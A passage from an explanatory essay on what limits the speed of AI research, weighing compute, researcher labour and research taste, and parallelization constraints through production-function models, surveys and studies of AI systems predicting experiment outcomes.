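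Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured compute directly by counting the hours of chip time that went into Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory.

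| Developer | Period or model | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8% |

The Olmo 3 figure is the most informative because it comes from a record of what the chips did. Development took 82.2% of the hours, not counting the generation of synthetic data on another machine. It included failed runs, searches for good settings, and tests of data mixtures and single components. The same institute had reported about 50% for an earlier set of models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger number of training stages, since each new stage needs its own trials. Development took 68.5% of the hours in pretraining, the long first stage in which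 a model learns from raw text, and more than 91% in every later stage of fine-tuning.

For the companies, the remainder is everything other than final runs, so it includes synthetic data and unreleased models as well as trial runs.

Denain and Wu also tested the prediction that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share does not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and falls to about 12% without it.

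These figures show that finding out what to train takes roughly three to nine times as much compute as training it. They don't show that compute is what holds research back, because a company will spend heavily on any input that is expensive and useful, and it may be short of other inputs too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that experiments' share of compute differs from their share of research spending, which also includes researchers' salaries. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

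Denain and Wu note that chips are idle more often during research than during final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. If chips often sit idle until people fix things, a laboratory is short of labour at those moments as well, which points against compute setting the pace. Morrison and colleagues infer from the idle time that experiments take an even larger share of the actual computation than of the spending, but that looks like a slip, since idle chips add to spending but not to computation.

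### The ceiling on what labour can add

Spending shares describe today's mix of compute and labour. To say what happens when labour grows a hundredfold and compute doesn't, economists use a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here K is compute, L is labour, and Y is the speed of research, each scaled so that today's value is 1. The elasticity of substitution, sigma (σ), measures how easily one input replaces the other, and equals 1/(1 − ρ). "Constant" means that σ is the same for every mix of inputs.

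When ρ is −1, σ is 0.5 and the formula reduces to Y = 2/(1/K + 1/L). This describes a project that takes six months of researchers' work followed by six months of experiments. Unlimited researchers could reduce the first six months to nothing, but the experiments would still take six months, so the project would finish at most twice as fast.

The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any negative ρ. As L grows without limit, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero and, with K still at 1, only the compute term is left:

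$$Y_{\max} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho} = 2^{1/|\rho|}$$

If ρ is −0.2, then σ is 0.83 and the ceiling is $2^5$, or 32. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

| σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 900 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | no limit |

With ten times the labour, the speeds in the table differ by less than a factor of two, so σ matters much less for an ordinary expansion of staff than for the 900-fold increase in Forethought's interviews. In this model, the interviewees' range of speedups, from 2 to 20 times, corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and about 0.93, but the comparison is loose because the imagined researchers were faster as well as more numerous.

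Equal weights are a convenient assumption, and the ceiling depends heavily on them. At today's mix, the weight on an input equals its share of research spending, if the laboratory divides its money sensibly. If salaries are a third of spending and compute is the rest, the ceiling drops from 32 to 7.6 ($1.5^5$) for a σ of 0.83, and from 2 to 1.5 for a σ of 0.5. A large compute share supports the compute view in this respect, because a higher weight on compute lowers the ceiling.

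A search that reaches its ceiling then slows down, because ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 in the idea production function, a search that had sped up 32-fold would be back at its original pace after software efficiency doubled five times.

Epoch's researchers made this kind of argument in a post that Forethought quotes. They cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and wrote that a value like that would end any acceleration driven by software alone before efficiency had improved tenfold. They added that they knew of no good estimate for AI research. Forethought calculates that a σ of about 0.7 gives a ceiling of roughly 6, but considers any ceiling below 10 implausible, because it thinks an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would surely find ways to shrink experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every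 part of the software. That is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. The manufacturing estimate isn't strong evidence either, since it comes from a different industry, in which the ratio of labour to capital varied much less than it would here.

### The rising cost of realistic trials

The formula holds compute fixed, but researchers need trial results, and better software reduces the compute each trial needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Forethought considers this one of the stronger objections to the compute view because it means software progress raises both inputs at once.

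The sceptic replies that the trials that matter are those close in size to the largest models. Some problems appear only at that scale, such as the runaway attention scores that the K2 team found at 53 billion parameters, and some improvements grow or shrink with scale. If a realistic trial has to use, say, 1% of the compute of the largest training run, it needs more compute as that run grows. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has historically increased training compute by about 100 times with each generation of GPT.

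A company with enough chips to repeat its largest run ten times a year could instead run 1,000 trials at 1% of that size. One generation later, a realistic trial needs 100 times as much compute, so the same chips can run only ten a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or 36-fold over three years. If a generation takes three years and the company buys enough chips to keep up with that growth, it can run about 360 realistic trials a year, about a third as many as before.

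A company that trained no larger models would avoid this squeeze, because a realistic trial would need no more compute than before. But better software would no longer let it run more of these trials. A trial at 1% of the largest run uses the same number of chip-hours however efficient the software is, so a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of trials.

Forethought disputes this argument. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world now has enough compute for far fewer near-frontier trials. If those trials were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and Forethought says that it hasn't.

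This is a good reply to the claim that near-frontier trials are a hard limit, but it doesn't show that they are unimportant. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, the later part of that period. Progress could have stayed steady for a while if the additional researchers and small trials made up for the drop in large trials.

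The limit on near-frontier experiments may also have eased recently at the richest companies. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a break with OpenAI's earlier pattern, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. OpenAI can afford more near-frontier trials each year as long as its experiment budget grows faster than the cost of its largest training runs.

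## The case that research effort sets the pace

More compute allows more trials, but someone still has to choose which ideas to test, find ways to test them with little compute, and work out what the results mean. People who think research effort sets the pace believe that laboratories do this work far from perfectly, so more or better labour could improve it a lot.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in work for Forethought, argue that once AI systems can do all of AI research, software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if the returns to research effort are above 1. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects any such acceleration to come mainly from AI systems that choose better experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, guesses that a company with a huge, fast and highly skilled AI workforce would make algorithmic progress about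 20 times as fast as one with only human workers and the same total compute.

### Stretching a fixed supply of chips

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) considers an AI system that does all of a laboratory's coding, very quickly and cheaply, while humans still choose the experiments. A team that received all of a company's compute today, instead of a fifth of it, might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be idle while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the same team could go about five times as fast, and the company could use its whole cluster for its most valuable project.

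They guessed that this flexibility would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They also included a factor of 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments, another of 1.2 to 2 for catching bugs early and stopping runs whose outcome is already clear, and one of up to 1.5 for testing more things in each run. After a small deduction because identical AI systems share blind spots, the combined estimate was 5.8, and they used 5 in their forecast.

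Multiplying the factors in a list like this probably overstates the total speedup, because the savings overlap. A laboratory that already runs tiny experiments, for example, has less to gain from stopping them early. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied factors in the same way for AI systems that also chose experiments as well as the best humans, they got 417, thought it was too high, and forecast 25 instead. They also calculated that the separate factors guessed by five researchers in Forethought's interviews multiplied to about 14 on average, while the same researchers' direct guesses at the overall speedup averaged about 5.

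Kokotajlo and Lifland also collected informal polls. The median respondent among 185 people on Twitter expected ten times the compute to make their research between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. Six AI safety researchers gave a median of 1.18 times, and expected to keep 60% of their speed with a tenth of their compute. If compute alone set the pace, they would keep 10%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% for researchers at leading laboratories, whose work needs more chips. This guess implies an elasticity of research speed with respect to compute of about 0.4.

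### Choosing ideas before testing them

On this view, judgement is the most important kind of research labour. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on how people learn from experience, divides research output into the number of experiments, the insight researchers get from each one, and the quality of the experiments they choose. Research taste, the skill of judging in advance which ideas are worth testing, determines the quality of the experiments.

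A simple model shows how much taste can be worth. Suppose that the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a judge scores each idea on the same scale before anyone tests it. Let q be the correlation between score and true quality, so that q is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses. Then

$$\text{quality} = q \times \text{score} + \text{error}$$

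The error averages zero whatever the score is. If the laboratory picks the idea with the highest of N scores, the expected score is the best of N draws, and

$$E[\text{quality of the top-scored idea}] = q \times E[\text{best of } N]$$

| Judge's correlation with true quality (q) | Top of 6 ideas | Top of 100 | Top of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
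| 1 | 1.27 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

A judge with a q of 0.5 gets as much from 6 ideas as a judge with a q of 0.25 gets from 100. The gap widens as the target rises. To expect a quality of 1, the better judge needs about 27 ideas and the worse one about 19,000.

Taste also makes each trial worth more. If a laboratory tests ten ideas picked at random, the best of them has an expected quality of about 1.5. If a judge with a q of 0.5 first picks the ten most promising ideas out of 100, the expected quality of the best rises to about 2.2. Random testing would need about 50 trials to match that, so in this example good judgement improves the expected best result as much as five times the experimental compute would. With a q of 0.25, the ten trials are worth about 23 random ones.

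In the same model, the number of ideas to choose from limits how much taste can help. If a perfect judge picks ten ideas to test out of 100, those ten trials are worth 100 random ones and no more. To make each trial worth a thousand random ones, a laboratory would need at least a thousand ideas for every one it tested, as well as a near-perfect judge. AI systems might easily supply the ideas. Good judgement is harder to get, because researchers learn taste by seeing how earlier experiments turned out, and what they learned goes out of date as the field moves to larger models and new methods. A laboratory that ran fewer trials to save compute might therefore see its q fall.

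### Taste in the AI Futures Model

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected about 4. The median of eight answers was 6.25, of which a factor of 3.25 came from choosing better experiments. This is weak evidence, since it rests on eight friends' guesses about a hypothetical company, but it suggests that researchers see large differences in research taste among their colleagues.

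The AI Futures Project later replaced this forecast with a fuller simulation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses a broader definition of taste, which includes setting research directions and learning from results. In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, and throughput combines compute with coding labour:

$$\text{research effort} = T \times \left[\alpha\,(C^{0.65})^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,(L^{0.5})^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

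Here T is taste, C is experimental compute, L is coding labour from people and AI systems, and α is the weight on compute. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 give extra compute and extra coders diminishing returns even before a shortage of one limits the other. The median value of ρ is −0.155, which makes the elasticity of substitution about 0.87, so compute eventually becomes a bottleneck as coding labour grows. The resulting limit on research speed is very uncertain, and the project's 90% range for the speed with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times today's.

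Because taste (T) multiplies the bracketed term, doubling it doubles research effort, while doubling both compute and coding labour raises research effort by only 41 to 57%. The conclusion that taste matters most therefore depends partly on T's position in the formula. If taste were another kind of labour inside the brackets, it would be limited in the same way as coding. The judge example gives some support for treating taste as a multiplier, because the better judge made each trial worth several random ones.

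The model also assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, or about 1.5 times for each standard deviation. In a survey of twelve people, the gain per standard deviation was about the same near the top of the range as across its upper half. In the model, a company's taste is the average over its researchers, and AI systems replace the people whose taste they surpass. The average may undervalue the few people who set directions for everyone else.

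As software improves, the AI systems' taste improves too. Suppose taste doubles m times whenever effective compute doubles. With a fixed supply of chips, software efficiency S then grows at a rate proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$, where β is the exponent from the idea production function. If m is greater than β, better taste accelerates progress even without more chips or better coding. With Lifland's parameters, this happens in 38% of simulations.

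Nobody has measured m beyond the human range. The model extends the human pattern upwards until it nears an assumed limit, so an AI system nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland earlier guessed that the best possible choice of experiments could beat the best human's by a factor of a thousand or more. They based this on seeing no sharp fall in returns at the top of the human range, which is weak evidence about returns a thousandfold above it. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the model's values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised how the model predicts when coding will be automated, using estimates of how much AI speeds up coding.

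### Can AI systems predict which ideas will work?

If AI systems can learn research taste, it should be possible to train one to predict results before anyone runs the experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and had a language model predict which method won on more of the paper's benchmarks. They trained it on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one method published after the model's training data ended.

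Before this training, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was right 51.9% of the time, even when it could look up related papers. OpenAI's more advanced reasoning models did about as badly. Training on the 6,000 pairs raised GPT-4.1 to 77%. The same training only raised the older GPT-3.5 from 45% to 53.7%, so the data probably contain no easy shortcut. Wen and colleagues also checked whether the trained system simply preferred newer methods, and found that it was about as accurate when the older method was better. On 35 unpublished ideas, which could not have leaked into its training data, it was right 63.6% of the time.

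They then gave 45 pairs on language models to 25 human researchers, five to each topic. The researchers' majority votes were right 48.9% of the time, against 64.4% for the trained system. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen afterwards, raised the human score to 60%, two pairs behind the system. The researchers also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would produce. Their individual answers matched the majority 75% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins.

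These accuracies give a rough estimate of q. If both ideas in a pair are random draws from a normal distribution, a judge picks the better one with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(q)/\pi$. An accuracy of 77% then corresponds to a q of about 0.75, 64.4% to 0.44, and 60% to 0.31. By the earlier arithmetic, a judge with a q of 0.75 would be worth a great deal of compute. But pairs from published papers aren't random draws, because the methods had already worked well enough to publish or to serve as a comparison. Nobody in the study had to judge whether a gain would survive in a model a thousand times larger, either.

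Later results support the same conclusion, with the same limits. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. After training, a model with only 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. A version trained to explain its choices reached 71.35%. But the main test set covers the same years as the training data, so a model could do well by learning which families of methods were winning at the time. The dataset also leaves out close pairs.

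AI systems do worse when the standard is expert opinion. Baig, Joren and Benton built the TASTE benchmark from 92 comparisons of proposals for AI safety research, where the right answer is the one that experienced researchers preferred. They estimate that such researchers score about 77% on it. Leading models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top. But the experts in Wen's study were no better than chance at predicting results, so agreeing with experts may not mean being right. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* uses a third standard, the speed at which a paper collects citations, which measures influence more than whether an idea works.

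### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt's guess of a 20-fold speedup rests on a thought experiment. He imagines three companies that use the same total compute but differ in how much time and talent they have.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Skill | All at the median of a leading AI company | A normal mix, including some of the best | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
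| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The automated company stands for AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so a calendar year feels like 50 years to them and their chips seem 50 times scarcer. Greenblatt first considers the slow company, whose staff would have one week to plan, run and learn from an enormous number of experiments. He guesses that the normal company would match their total progress in a tenth of a year or less. The step from the normal company to the automated one is similar, with an even larger increase in staff, so he argues that it should speed up progress at least 10 times, and probably about 20 times. Anyone who thinks that the slow company would be severely slowed, but that the automated one would gain little, has to explain why today's mix of labour and compute happens to be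 at the point where adding labour stops helping much.

One explanation is that cutting an input can slow research more than raising it by the same factor speeds research up. In the production function from the previous section, with equal weights on compute and labour and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, cutting labour 50-fold makes research 25 times slower, while raising it 50-fold makes research only twice as fast. At 0.87, the elasticity implied by the AI Futures Model, the cut makes research about 9.5 times slower and the increase makes it about 5 times faster. Only at an elasticity of 1 are the slowdown and the speedup equal, at about 7-fold. So a reader can believe that the slow company would do research far more slowly and still expect automation to speed research up only a little.

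Greenblatt's answer is to imagine aliens who work 50 times more slowly than humans, with only median researchers and the same chips. If they ran the same thought experiment, their step up would be from the slow company to the normal one. Humans have no reason to think their own position is different unless they know that returns start to fall at about the human level. A critic can reply that companies choose their mix of labour and compute, spending on each until another dollar on either would bring the same gain, so the present mix is not arbitrary. Greenblatt doubts this, because compute per researcher has changed enormously since 2012 and companies can't hire much faster people at any price. The record of those changes is a better test than the thought experiment.

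Another objection is that the slow company does badly partly because AI research has adapted to today's ratio of staff to chips. A company that suddenly had 625,000 chips per employee would not know how to use them. If the field had grown up with that ratio, training runs would finish in a day and software would choose most of the settings automatically. A slow company in that field would do much better than the one most readers imagine, which weakens the analogy, though it is hard to say by how much.

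Readers' intuitions may also reflect the limits of the hardware. Using 50 times as many chips doesn't make a training run 50 times as fast, because the chips have to exchange data. Readers are supposed to ignore this in the thought experiment, but that is hard to do when imagining a one-week deadline. Suppose the slow company's staff worked one four-hour session a year for 50 years, on 200,000 chips that ran throughout. The total labour and compute would be about the same, but most people would expect the company to achieve much more. This suggests that the original intuition is partly about the time experiments take, which faster researchers wouldn't shorten.

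### More researchers and better ones

The thought experiment changes the number, speed and skill of the researchers all at once. The idea production function also combines these, in effect, into a single quantity of research effort, so enough weak researchers can make up for any strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, if so, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

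The example with the judge shows why adding researchers is a poor substitute for better judgment. Doubling the staff might double the list of ideas from 100 to 200, but with a q of 0.25, that raises the expected quality of the top-scored idea only from 0.63 to 0.69. Raising q to 0.5 doubles the expected quality. *Does AI speed up research?*, an essay on the economics of AI, argues similarly that human researchers differ so much in taste that doubling their number doesn't double output.

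Davidson gets around the problem by converting only small differences in skill into numbers of researchers. Some number of average people can match one person who is slightly better than average, even if no number of them can match a genius. He might find, for example, that one standard deviation of skill is equivalent to tripling the number of researchers, which speeds up progress 1.5 times. He then assumes that every further standard deviation brings the same 1.5-fold gain. This treats a superhuman AI researcher as an absurdly large number of ordinary ones, and he hopes that the error in adding ever more people cancels the error in treating skill as people. His assumptions implied that ten times the effective training compute would make research 4 times as fast, whereas a calculation based on Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey gave 2.2 times.

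Tadepalli separates the two. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and AI systems can do some share of them. He calls that share capability. Efficiency is the amount of work an AI system does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do, so it acts like the number of AI researchers. The tasks complement one another, which means that plenty of work on one can't fully make up for a shortage on another. If α is the share that AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, then however many AI researchers there are, research output can't exceed

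$$L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where L is the number of human researchers. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, AI systems that can do half of the tasks raise output at most 5.9-fold, and AI systems that can do 90% raise it at most about 370-fold. More efficient AI workers can't lift that ceiling. But capability alone isn't enough either, because it spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. If the chips supply as much labour as nine times the human staff, total output can't pass ten times what the humans produce alone.

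For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, both capability and efficiency have to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli estimates a return to research for each, where a return above 1 meets this condition, and counts only labour as the research input. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, while the work that AI systems did per unit of compute grew about 2.5-fold, which gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency. For capability, he uses the length of task that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He calculates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human work, and gets a return of 3.45.

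The ranges for both returns are wide, 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that this 49% is not the probability of a runaway acceleration. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

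This seems to contradict the AI Futures Project, which expects better taste rather than more AI workers to drive any acceleration, but part of the conflict is about definitions. In Tadepalli's model, an AI system that does the same task better counts as more efficient, so a rise in taste could appear as a rise in efficiency. He also assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a task, so many mediocre attempts at choosing an experiment would add up to one very good choice. This is a smaller version of the earlier problem with the students and Radford.

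His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. The compute in it only runs AI researchers, so his results show when AI labour can replace human labour, but not whether a shortage of compute for experiments would slow a laboratory full of excellent AI researchers.

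## The case that parallel work sets the limit

On the third view of what limits AI research, buying more chips and running more AI researchers at once would not keep speeding up the research, because a laboratory also has to divide the work into different tasks, carry them out at the same time and combine the results.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the fullest statement of this view in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A company that doubles every input to a factory can at least double its output by building the same factory again, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery, because a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. Trammell also imagines a robot factory that brings in more engineers to raise its productivity. However many arrive, productivity won't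 double within ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

### A ceiling on useful research effort

Trammell gives the name "parallelization technology" to whatever lets many researchers work usefully at once. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate several AI agents on one project. In his model, effective research input equals the scarcer of two things, the raw input (R) and the amount of input that current parallelization technology can put to use (P). A simple way to add this to the idea production function is

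$$\dot A = \min(R, P)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

While R is below P, this is the usual equation. Once R passes P, extra researchers add nothing until someone raises P. Trammell thinks P has usually stayed ahead of R in the past, so historical data on research can't show how high P is.

Automation could change that, because R grows in proportion to software efficiency once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If P grows at least as fast as research input, the ceiling never matters and the standard result holds. If P grows more slowly, but fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, progress accelerates less sharply. If P grows only fast enough to offset that difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress then continues at a steady exponential rate.

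For example, suppose λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so the returns to research effort, r, are 2. Suppose also that the laboratory has just reached the ceiling and that its next doubling of software efficiency takes a year.

| Rise in the ceiling each time software efficiency doubles | Growth rate after ten doublings, compared with the start | Time taken by the ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 times as fast | 3.3 years |
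| 62% | 4 times as fast | 5.8 years |
| 41% | the same | 10 years |
| none | 1/32 as fast | 75 years |

All four rows have an r of 2, which guarantees acceleration in the standard model but here is compatible with anything from rapid acceleration to near-stagnation. Historical estimates of r remain useful because an r below 1 still rules out acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. When r is above 1, forecasters also need to know how quickly the ceiling rises, and Trammell says hardly anyone has studied this.

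The ceiling limits how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell lists better research taste in each AI system as a separate way for automation to speed up research, so his argument most weakens forecasts that rely on an enormous number of AI researchers and does little to weaken those that rely mainly on taste.

### Steps that have to wait

One source of the ceiling is serial depth, the chain of research steps that must happen in order however many workers there are. Within a training run, each update to a model's weights starts from the weights left by the previous one. More chips can process more text per update or run more models side by side, but the updates still come one after another. Serial depth also exists between runs, as when Moonshot's researchers learned from one run that the Muon optimizer needed weight decay.

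Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 weeks, and ten of those weeks consist of steps that have to happen in sequence. Ten researchers could split the other 90 weeks among them and finish in 19. A hundred would need 10.9 weeks and a thousand about 10.1. No number of researchers could finish in less than ten weeks, so the project can go at most ten times as fast. In general, if a share S of the work is sequential and N workers split the rest evenly, then

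$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{S + (1-S)/N}$$

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out this limit for computer programs in 1967. *Amdahl's Law for AI Agents* (2026), a blog post by the software company Electric, recounts this and applies the limit to AI agents.

The exponent λ in the idea production function makes each additional researcher less useful than the last, but never useless. With λ at 0.4, one published estimate, a hundredfold rise in researchers speeds up discovery about 6.3 times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, which gives a factor of 32.

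| Researchers, compared with today | Speed with λ = 0.4 | Speed with λ = 0.75 | Speed if a tenth of the work is sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 6.3 | 32 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 times | 16 | 178 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 251 | 31,623 | 10 |

Up to a few hundred times today's number of researchers, the sequential tenth slows research less than a λ of 0.4 does. The ceiling makes a large difference only beyond that point, and no laboratory has increased its research staff by such a factor in a short time. We therefore can't distinguish the two using evidence from ordinary hiring. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a middle position, in which a growing population of AI researchers might take on the most easily divided tasks first. The remaining tasks would then be harder to divide, so λ would fall as the population grew.

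A laboratory with plenty of chips can sometimes avoid waiting by testing every possible next step in advance. Suppose a method needs three choices in a row, each with ten options, and the best option at each stage depends on the earlier choices. Researchers working in sequence need three rounds of ten trials, or 30 in all. To finish in one round, they would have to try all 1,000 combinations. With ten choices, working in sequence takes 100 trials and finishing in one round takes 10 billion. Trammell points out that a laboratory can't find the best model of 10 trillion parameters by building every possible one, because even with one bit per parameter there would be $2^{10\text{ trillion}}$ of them. If the three choices don't affect one another, though, the researchers can run the 30 trials at once and combine the winners. How much of AI research must be done in sequence therefore depends on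 how strongly its improvements interact.

Economists have reached a related conclusion about military and industrial research. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modelled mathematically the idea that the Air Force should run competing projects early in a development programme, while they are cheap. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that companies earn more by combining parallel and sequential trials, and that it pays to back more approaches when each one is less likely to succeed. By the same logic, a laboratory can try many ideas at once on small models but has to be more selective with large runs.

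### How long each step takes

The obvious reply to an argument from serial depth is that faster chips shorten every step in the chain. AI systems that think faster than people also shorten the thinking steps, though they still have to wait for training runs. Trammell accepts that technology can speed up the chain and claims only that extra workers can't.

The length of a whole development cycle matters even when its steps get faster. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the loop in which better AI systems help build their successors. Suppose each gain in research ability produces a further gain twice as large, and a cycle takes six months. Gains can then at most double every six months, however much research the laboratory does in between. Burtsev assumed six months for illustration, and he notes that constraints on parallel work and coordination could limit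 progress before the cycle length does.

When r is above 1 and AI does all the research, the standard equation implies that software efficiency becomes infinite on a particular date. A fixed minimum cycle time would also prevent this. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay for Forethought, shows that efficiency can't become infinite on a particular date unless the cycle time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Growth could still be faster than exponential with a minimum cycle time, so the minimum offers little reassurance to anyone worried about very rapid progress.

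### Duplicated and correlated work

The second source of Trammell's ceiling is the need for coordination. A million AI researchers help only if they can avoid duplicating one another's plans, learn from one another's results, spread out over the promising directions and combine their work.

Duplication alone can cap the gains from adding researchers. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas worth testing and every researcher picks one at random. A hundred researchers would cover about 95 ideas, 1,000 would cover 632, and 10,000 would cover practically all of them. A hundredfold increase in staff therefore covers only about ten times as many ideas. With a shared list, 1,000 researchers could cover everything, but any more would have nothing to do until someone thought of new ideas. Competing companies can't easily share a list. Bulut and Moschini (2005), in *Parallel Research, Multiple Intellectual Property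 Right Protection Instruments*, cite a finding from economic models of patent races that competing firms choose more similar projects than would be best for society.

Researchers can also avoid exact duplication and still think alike, which is a particular problem for copies of one AI model. In the earlier model of normally distributed ideas, the best of 1,000 independent ideas has an expected quality of 3.24. If every pair of ideas has a correlation of c, the expected best is

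$$\sqrt{1-c} \times E[\text{best of } N]$$

because the part that all the ideas share doesn't improve with more draws. At a correlation of 0.75, the best of 1,000 ideas has an expected quality of only 1.62, about what twelve independent researchers with one idea each would produce. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI research ideas, so 0.75 is only an example. Trammell considers the problem severe for current systems. He writes that even if every copy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

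Integration becomes harder as the number of results grows. Ten improvements form 45 pairs in which one might interfere with the other, and a hundred form 4,950. Human review can also cause delays. When METR (2026) had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, it judged that only about 70% of the best agents' contributions met the project maintainer's standard for adoption.

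Better organisation helps with parallel work. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes AI agents that formed separate teams for architecture, training schedule and optimizer, so they could advance several lines of work at once. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) found that agents with shared experience and specialised roles produced chip code that ran in 1.9 to 27.5% less time than code from agents working independently. Such methods raise P in Trammell's model, but these results don't show whether P can rise as fast as the number of AI researchers.

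### Copies of one good researcher

Some defenders of the standard models think λ should be close to 1 for AI researchers. They imagine a laboratory that can either make n copies of one of its most talented researchers or hire n more people. The copies start without any new ideas or training of their own, but they can retrain and develop new ideas, as engineers do all the time. The hires come from a limited pool, so each is likely to be weaker than the one before. They conclude that the copies should do at least as well as the hires, and that research output should rise almost in proportion to the number of copies.

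Critics of this argument accept that a few copies would roughly multiply a researcher's output. But they expect a large company staffed entirely by copies to suffer from groupthink, because all the copies would share the same background and blind spots. Some also point out that giving a language model exponentially more computing time yields only steady gains in accuracy. Defenders reply that those results concern one task at a time, while copies would work on many different tasks.

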